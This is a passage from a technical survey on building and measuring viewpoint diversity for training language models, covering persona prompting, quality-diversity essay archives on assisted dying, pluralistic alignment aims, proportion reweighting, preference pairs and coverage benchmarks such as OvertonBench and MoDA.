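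Having personas discuss a question together can undo part of the variety they add. In Yao's experiments, biographies raised the number of kinds of opinion by only 15% when five personas discussed each question for three rounds, but by 82% when each persona was interviewed separately with two neutral follow-up questions. Telling the personas to seek disagreement in the discussions didn't increase the spread. The discussions did bring up many opinions that the interviews lacked, so a developer who can make the extra model calls could use both. Debates that stop once the speakers agree, as in Liu and colleagues' set-up, are less suitable for building a response pool, where the disagreement should be kept.

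### Stereotypes and flattened groups

*Flattening* means that personas from one group answer more alike than the group's real members do. Suppose 60% of a group support assisted dying and 40% oppose it. A model given only a person's group membership predicts that person's view most accurately by always answering "support", which is right 60% of the time. A model that answered in the true proportions would be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A developer who used the more accurate model to simulate a hundred members of the group would therefore get a hundred supporters.

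Accuracy on surveys is a poor test of variety. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 pre-registered studies on *digital twins*, personas built from a real person's answers to more than 500 questions. Each twin and its human counterpart answered the same new questions, which covered 164 outcomes in all. The researchers calculated accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a share of the answer scale. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who scored higher than others had twins who did too.

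| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 that a model with no information reaches. The long record improved the correlation, but at 0.197 it is still weak, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which had models fill in personality questionnaires for particular people, likewise warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured the individual. In that study, GPT-4 gave the most convincing evidence of capturing individuals, but only for some traits.

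Persona prompting is also least accurate on the questions and people that matter most for an archive. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini and found the lowest accuracy on questions where people's answers varied most, and for people with unusual answers. Contested questions draw these varied answers, and an archive's rare cells depend on people whose answers are unusual.

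A better model can't fully solve this, because demographics are a weak guide to what someone thinks. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which demographics explained less than 10% of the variation in most subjective tasks. Matching a bank of personas to the census doesn't help enough either. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that a bank can have exactly the right mix of ages, sexes and regions and still misrepresent opinion within each group.

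Adding demographic details to a prompt can even make a model's answers match real people's less closely. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' answers with those of US respondents to the World Values Survey, using more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Adding up to eight facts about the respondent did not clearly improve agreement overall and often lowered it. Agreement fell mostly on a few questions and for underrepresented groups. Both models were small, and one was the old Llama 2, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

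Stereotyping exaggerates the differences between groups, and it can occur alongside flattening. Xiao and colleagues assigned personas high or low levels of personality traits and then gave them a personality test. In the models that followed the descriptions most faithfully, the high and low groups scored more than six standard deviations apart, and in one model the gap was 13.7. Personality researchers call a gap of two standard deviations huge. A devout persona writing about assisted dying might similarly mention only God, although many religious people also worry about palliative care or pressure from relatives.

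The wording of a persona prompt makes some difference. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that suggesting a persona's group through a name and using an interview format reduced stereotyped words in the personas' self-descriptions and, with most models, made the descriptions more varied.

### Searching for a varied set of speakers

Several recent systems apply something close to quality-diversity search to personas. Paglieri and colleagues evolved a program that writes personas, so that it could be reused on new topics. The program first gives each persona a position on the chosen axes, then expands that position into a full description. The personas answer a questionnaire, and six measures score how widely their answers spread. The search kept the best program for each measure in each of ten separate populations.

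On questionnaires not used in the search, the best program's personas covered 82% of the space of possible answers, compared with 73% for Nemotron Personas and 65% for a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written with diversity as its goal. The best program also led in the comparison with human personality data described earlier, with 62.9% coverage compared with 54.1% for the next best. The search took three days and about 25 million calls to a Gemma model, but developers need to run it only once.

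These scores partly reflect how well the model follows instructions, since a persona described as distrustful will choose distrustful answers. Paglieri and colleagues also had the personas tell jokes and respond to a car crash. Ordinary personas stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while the evolved ones showed a wider range of reactions, including open frustration. That is encouraging for filling cells that require firm opposition, but the experiment did not include essays on contested questions.

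Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Breaking Homogeneity* that choosing representative personas is a different goal from getting varied answers. They picked two small sets of personas from the same bank, one to be close to as many of the other personas as possible and one whose members were as far apart from each other as possible. 90% of the bank's personas were close to the first set, and only 0.5% were close to the second. The second set still gave more varied answers in all six matched comparisons, across both tasks where they tried this.

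They also evolved new personas at the edges of the bank. On open-ended queries from real users, the effective number of different answers among 50, measured by the Vendi Score, was 1.39 without personas, 2.17 with random ones and 2.81 with evolved ones. Random personas therefore produced more than half of the gain. Across 14 set-ups, the correlation between the spread among personas and the spread among answers was only 0.40 on one task, which is too uncertain to rule out zero, and 0.55 on the other, so developers need to measure the spread among answers directly.

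*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) describes a system that answers surveys using personas built from attributes such as ideology and values. The system measures how evenly the personas divide on each question, using the entropy measure introduced earlier for values, divided by its maximum. An even split on a yes-or-no question scores 1, and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. For the questions with the lowest scores, the system writes new personas designed to disagree, much as an archive search might aim at empty cells. It then weights the personas so that their combined answers match some of the questions in a real survey. On the questions not used for weighting, it improved on simpler prompting by 41%, and it cost about 80 cents per survey.

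This can work even if no single persona resembles a real person, because only the weighted total has to be right. But a survey answer is only a choice between options, so fifty personas could split between yes and no in exactly the right proportions and still give only one reason for each answer. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) also evolves a program that writes varied personas, but those personas differ in how they behave as users of an AI system, so its axes of variation would not suit essays.

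### Who speaks, and what the answer contains

If a developer asks a model for a Catholic nurse's view on assisted dying, the model has to guess whether she supports it. It will probably write that she opposes it because life is sacred. Many Catholic nurses do think that, but others don't, and readers can't tell from the essay that her position was a guess.

Unlike persona prompting, which fixes the speaker, an archive fixes the stance and the value. It doesn't record who holds the view, or whether anyone does.

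The best argument for personas is that they can bring in reasons nobody thought to put on an axis. A vet, for instance, might accept ending an animal's suffering but oppose the bill after seeing owners have pets put down because they couldn't afford treatment. Few designers would think to include a cell for that argument. Yao suggests that an occupation brings a wide range of associations, whereas added demographic facts may narrow them towards a stereotype. This would explain why the single sentence did so well.

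If a developer generates 24 essays with 24 personas, the essays may all make the same argument in different voices. Sorting them into a grid, as suggested for sampled essays, matters more for personas than for plain requests, because a persona's biography makes an essay look distinctive even when its argument is the usual one.

Essays from either method can't be taken to represent a group's views. The model writes both the essay in the voice of an imaginary disabled campaigner and the essay for the cell "against, protection of the vulnerable", so labelling either one as a disabled person's view would mislead readers.

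A persona can also include the position, as in "a vet who opposes legalisation to protect vulnerable people". The model then doesn't have to guess the position, and the prompt keeps the occupation, which seems to be the most useful part. In the earlier plan of 20 direct requests for each of 24 cells, each request in a cell could use a different occupation with almost no extra computation.

### Personas inside an archive

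An archive search could use personas to generate its first answers, which would give it a wider start than one default essay. It could also use them to guide mutation, with an instruction such as "rewrite this essay to give the reason a rural doctor would find most important". In both cases the judge should file the essay by its argument, regardless of persona. If the rural doctor's essay only repeats its parent's argument in a new setting, the search should reject it.

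The one published test of personas as mutation instructions is a safety-testing paper, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which added them to a quality-diversity method that writes test prompts. The diversity score was 0.61 without personas, 0.49 to 0.60 with one fixed persona, and 0.62 to 0.67 when a model invented personas to suit each prompt. A fixed persona made the prompts more alike, probably because they all began to sound like the same person. The score counts repeated words, so even the best result doesn't show that the ideas were more varied. In a small later user study, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), participants found rewrites by personas more "organic" than rewrites by fixed category. Nobody appears to have tested personas with quality-diversity search on contested questions.

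Persona prompting would also produce more essays with invented doctors, which is a problem if the judge overrates them. The prompt should therefore tell the model to use the persona to find a reason and then leave the persona out of the essay. A cell with a personal tone may need a narrator, in which case the developer could give the competing essays the same kind of narrator.

A direct test would be to run the same search with and without occupations in the mutation prompts and have readers count the distinct arguments in each archive.

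## Training a model on the archive

Developers should use a finished archive differently depending on how they want the trained model to answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three aims. *Overton pluralism* means that an answer covers all the reasonable views on a question. *Steerable pluralism* means that the model faithfully expresses whichever view someone requests. *Distributional pluralism* means that, over many answers, views appear in the same proportions as in a chosen population.

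Asked about assisted dying, an Overton-pluralistic model would set out the whole debate in one reply. A steerable model would write a firm case against legalisation on request. A distributional model, asked 100 times, would support legalisation about as often as the public does. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that success at one aim doesn't establish success at another. For example, a model can list many views that nobody holds, or respond to a request for a group's view with a stereotype.

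For an Overton-pluralistic answer, the developer needs one essay for each distinct argument. Tone and popularity don't matter, but someone must hold the view.

To make a model steerable, the developer can turn each cell's label into an instruction, such as "argue against legalisation because it endangers vulnerable people", and train the model to reply with that cell's elite essay. Giving every cell equal weight helps here, because the model then trains on rare views as often as common ones.

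Two elites with different stances or values could also be used for a simpler exercise, in which the model learns to recognise which answer expresses a described value. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models that had lost steerability and trained them only on this kind of recognition. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on unseen questions, while the models largely kept their default views. The recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, which may explain part of the gain.

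### From equal cells to the proportions people hold

For distributional pluralism, an archive has the wrong proportions. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked Americans whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, and found six distinct views. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. About 5% accepted some regulation but affirmed the right to bear arms. In an archive with one essay per view, each of these would make up a sixth of the training data. The developer can correct this by giving every example of view z the weight

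$$w_z = \frac{p_z}{a_z}$$

where p is the share of people who hold the view and a is its share of the training examples. The 61% view gets a weight of 0.61 ÷ (1/6), or 3.66, and the 5% view gets 0.30, so the first counts about 12 times as much. Showing the model one essay 12 times could teach it that essay's wording, so it is better to write a dozen different essays for the common view.

The developer can take real proportions from the Ipsos poll on assisted dying, in which 30% supported legalisation regardless of funding, 34% supported it only with more money for palliative care, and 17% opposed it. If these groups correspond to the "for", "conditional" and "against" rows, and the developer leaves out everyone else, the weights are 1.11, 1.26 and 0.63. The poll doesn't show how many supporters care most about autonomy and how many about suffering. Splitting each row equally would be a guess,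 so the developer would need a survey of people's main reasons.

Correct totals can also hide errors about groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, option A is chosen by 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size. A model that reverses the two groups still gets the overall figure of 50% right. On assisted dying, such a model could match national opinion while swapping the views of religious and secular people. Weighting by group would avoid this, but survey estimates for small groups are uncertain.

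Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards the proportions in its weighted examples, whereas preference training exaggerates the majority preference. Slocum and colleagues calculate that if the starting model produces two answers equally often and 80% of raters prefer one, a model trained on those preferences with a typical penalty for departing from the starting model gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

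Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the usual penalty into a reward for variety, with weight α, and a penalty for straying from the starting model, with weight β. The probability of an answer that a share p of raters prefer becomes

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

where π_ref is its probability under the starting model. At α = 1, the majority's share in the example returns to 80%. In practice, the method worked best between the usual setting and full proportionality. One possible reason is that some disagreement in preference data is noise, which a proportional model would reproduce.

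Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the proportions directly. Their method, *stance-distribution matching*, adds a penalty when the mix of stances in a model's answers departs from a target. In theory, the final share of view s is

$$p^{*}(s) \;\propto\; p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\, q(s)^{a}$$

where p_RLHF is the view's share after ordinary training, q is its target share, and a rises from 0 towards 1 as the penalty grows. Suppose ordinary training produces 99% support for legalisation and the target is 60%. The final share is about 92% at a = 0.5 and 70% at a = 0.9. The correction changes only how often each view appears, so the model can still learn to prefer better essays within each view.

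In a preliminary test on cultural values, the method moved a Llama model's stances closer to the target. But the method pools stances over all the relevant prompts, so a model could meet the target by always supporting one bill and always opposing another. The developer would need to check the proportions of stances on any single contested question.

### Candidate sets and preference pairs

The most direct use of an archive is to have people choose among its essays. Four elites with different stances and values give most readers something close to their own view. The Community Alignment study found that models learned values much better from varied sets than from independent answers. The developer should keep each reader's choices separate, because a majority vote would discard the disagreement that the set was built to reveal.

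Preference pairs chosen by a judge need more care because elites from different cells can differ in stance as well as quality. If essays for legalisation usually win, training makes the model more likely to support legalisation, even if the judge was supposed to reward good reasoning. Random pairing often produces pairs that differ in stance. With 24 elites, 192 of the 276 possible pairs (70%) do. Dierking and colleagues also found default collapse and steerability loss under DPO, when one side of a cultural divide won every pair.

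Pairs from within one cell avoid this because both essays share a stance and a value. A standard reward model learns from a pair by reducing

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

where r(x) is the reward for the winner and r(y) the reward for the loser. As with the judge's scores earlier, any bonus for a stance cancels within a cell, so these pairs give the reward model no reason to favour either side, though a judge's preference for milder versions of a view remains. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of training on contested questions.

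To make within-cell pairs, the developer also has to save the essays that each elite defeated, which the search normally discards. The training prompt should then name the cell, so that the model learns to write a better case against legalisation when someone asks for one.

Pairs of essays from different cells can help teach a model to follow requests for a particular kind of answer. The opposing essay is preferred when the prompt asks for opposition, and the supporting essay is preferred when it asks for support. Each essay is preferred once and rejected once, so the only consistent pattern for the model to learn is to follow the request.

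### Whether varied examples train a better model

When a model is fine-tuned directly on elites, a more varied archive does not always produce a better model. *SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) tested this in mathematics by having one model write new problems and training another on them. Problems counted as higher quality if the second model solved them less often, provided it solved them sometimes. The usable problems from a quality-diversity search covered about 3,000 combinations of mathematical skills, compared with about 2,000 for a plain method that only varied the original problems. But accuracy on a standard test rose from 38% before training on any new problems to 44% with the search's problems and 47% with the plain method's.

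A flawed quality score may explain this result. Hard problems were more likely to have faulty solutions, and the search kept using those problems as parents. The plain method also produced usable problems more consistently.

The researchers then selected training sets in several ways from one pool of problems made by the plain method, and compared sets of equal size. Selecting for both quality and diversity did best at nearly every size. A model trained on about 32,000 examples selected this way reached 45.5%, close to the 47% that the best model reached with 500,000. On a harder, less familiar test, with 96 attempts per problem, a model trained on a diverse selection solved 25% of the problems, compared with 19% for one trained on a random selection.

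Essays have no checkable answers, so a developer can't use these figures to predict how training on an archive of essays about assisted dying would affect a model. The figures do show that collecting varied examples doesn't guarantee a better model. The developer should therefore compare training on the archive with training on the best sampled essay for each cell, using the same number of examples.

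### Measuring how many views an answer covers

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built the most direct measure of Overton pluralism, OvertonBench, also called OP-Bench. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, so the list of views came from people's agreements and not from a model or an embedding. A view counts as covered if its holders give the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. If W is the set of views on a question,

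$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of views in } W \text{ that the answer covers}}{|W|}$$

An answer that covered only the 61% and 5% views on gun control would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score, which weights views by popularity, would be about 0.66. A developer should report both, because the weighted score falls only slightly when a rare view is missing, while the unweighted score falls by the same amount whether the missing view is rare or held by the majority.

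The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted measure. Even when the researchers counted a view as covered if any of the models represented it, the score was only 0.687. The second measure suits a response pool, where each essay may take one side as long as the pool covers the debate. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

Human ratings are slow to collect, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking. The prompt included the participant's written view and ratings of other answers, so a developer would still need some human data for a new question.

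The DebateQA benchmark works from reference answers instead. A small language model reads the answer A and then measures how predictable each reference answer a_i has become. The score for n references is

$$\text{PD} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{PPL}(a_i \mid A)$$

where PPL, or perplexity, is low when the text is easy to predict. A lower total is therefore better. Xu and colleagues found that this measure ranked models much as people did, with a correlation of about 0.82. But longer answers scored better, and GPT-4o's lead over two rivals narrowed when the answers had the same length.

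Answers that cover many topics can also seem to cover many views when they don't. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared human and model book reviews. Gemini 2.5 with personas mentioned 98% of the topics human reviewers raised, but every model covered a considerably smaller share of the reviewers' perspectives than of their topics. An essay could likewise mention palliative care without giving the argument that poor care makes a choice less free.

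Tests should include prompts in which the user states an opinion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's free-form responses into separate claims and counts how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the user's belief was revealed to the model.

### Training one answer to cover the debate

A model can also write a summary of the elites from different cells. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) is the closest existing system. In it, several models, each trained on a different community's writing, comment on a question, and another model combines their comments into one reply. This improved coverage of values by up to 50.3%. An archive could replace the community models during training, so users would need only the finished model.

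Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained single models to give such replies without a special prompt. Their data came from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations with several perspectives on each. They removed near-duplicate perspectives and had Qwen3-14B write 16,000 example replies. Each reply lists its perspectives and then summarises them. After fine-tuning small models on these examples, the researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several replies to a prompt and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. The reward was

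$$R = \alpha_{\text{cov}}\, r_{\text{cov}} + \alpha_{\text{uniq}}\, r_{\text{uniq}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

where r_cov is the share of reference perspectives that the reply covers and r_uniq is the share of its perspectives that are distinct. Coverage could contribute up to 1.5 points, uniqueness 0.3 and format 0.2. An embedding model, retrained for the task, matched the perspectives in the reply to the references. Each could match only once, so repeating an argument earned no extra coverage.

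The table first gives the average probability that a reply expresses each reference perspective, as estimated by a separate model. It then gives the score on an adjusted version of OP-Bench, with a model as judge.

| Model | Reference perspectives | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
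| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained model easily beat GPT-5.4 on the first test but scored slightly below it on the second. The training data and the first test both came from ValuePrism, a collection of perspectives written by a model and reviewed by people. Part of the larger gain on the first test may therefore come from learning how ValuePrism divides up a question. On the second test, the trained model still clearly outperformed the original Qwen model.

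Each part of the reward mattered in tests with a smaller Qwen model. Without the uniqueness reward, replies kept growing longer as training pushed the model toward more matches. Giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage lowered the first score from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five reference perspectives. Dropping the one-to-one matching lowered it to 39.4.

For assisted dying, a developer could use the archive's arguments as the reference perspectives. The model would then get no reward for an argument missing from the archive, so the developer should add arguments from people before training begins.

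### Training variety into the model

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, is the main alternative because it needs no archive. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with an instruction such as "You are role 3" that gives each role a number but no personality. Each answer earns more reward if it differs from the other five. With the notation slightly simplified, the reward for answer i is

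$$r_i = \lambda_q\, r_{\text{qual},i} + \lambda_d\, g_i\, d_i + \text{penalties}, \qquad d_i = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - e_i \cdot e_j}{2}$$

where e is an answer's embedding and the two λs set the weights of quality and diversity. The distance d is measured to the nearest other answer, so two identical answers both get zero for diversity, however unusual they are. The penalties are for excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting, which are easy ways to look different.

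The gate g is 1 if a reward model scores the answer at or above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold depends on the prompt:

$$\tau = s_{\min} + c\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

Here s_min, s̄ and s_max are the lowest, average and highest scores of five answers from the original model, and c controls how strict the gate is. If those scores are 4, 6 and 9 and c is 0.5, an answer needs at least 5.5 to earn any diversity reward, so a bizarre answer that scores lower gets none.

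Two earlier methods combine quality and variety differently. DivPO builds preference pairs in which a rare, high-quality answer is preferred to a common, low-quality one. On a contested question, the two answers in a pair could take different stances, and training on such pairs could teach the model to prefer whichever side it had rarely taken. DARLING multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, so an answer with 0.5 on both gets 0.25, while one with 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for diversity gets 0.09.

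The table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning. Diversity is the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended user queries, and accuracy is the average over seven general tests.

| Method | Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.132 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, same data as MoDA | 0.203 | 57.9% |
| DARLING, its own data | 0.185 | 62.7% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 66.2% |
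| MoDA | 0.482 | 73.2% |

In the shades-of-blue test from the start, MoDA named 40 shades instead of 18. Users can leave out the role number to get one ordinary answer, and accuracy was measured this way. Two of the seven tests account for more than four-fifths of the accuracy gain, and with reasoning switched on, accuracy rose by only one point. The result is therefore better evidence that variety need not reduce accuracy than that it improves accuracy.

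Variety reduced quality in some cases. With reasoning on, diversity on the user queries rose from 0.136 to 0.909, but quality on NoveltyBench, a separate test of varied answers, fell from 4.90 to 3.39. A model from another family learned to begin answers with needless phrases such as "As a model", which the reward model did not penalise. In further experiments, using role numbers without training produced much less variety, and training on diversity alone caused the accuracy of answers given under the roles to collapse.

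MoDA's main weakness on contested questions is that it measures variety by embedding distance and never checks stance. Six differently worded essays for legalisation could score higher than three for and three against that use similar language. The method allows other measures of distance, so a developer could have a judge reward answers that differ in stance or main reason, but this would require many more judge calls and introduce the judge's errors.

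The numbered roles also have no fixed meaning. Role 4 might oppose assisted dying on religious grounds in one reply and support it in the next, whereas a model trained on labelled elites could learn to give the religious case on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* also acknowledges that the training adds no outside material, so variety can't exceed what the original model can produce. An archive has the same limit unless the developer starts it with essays written by people.
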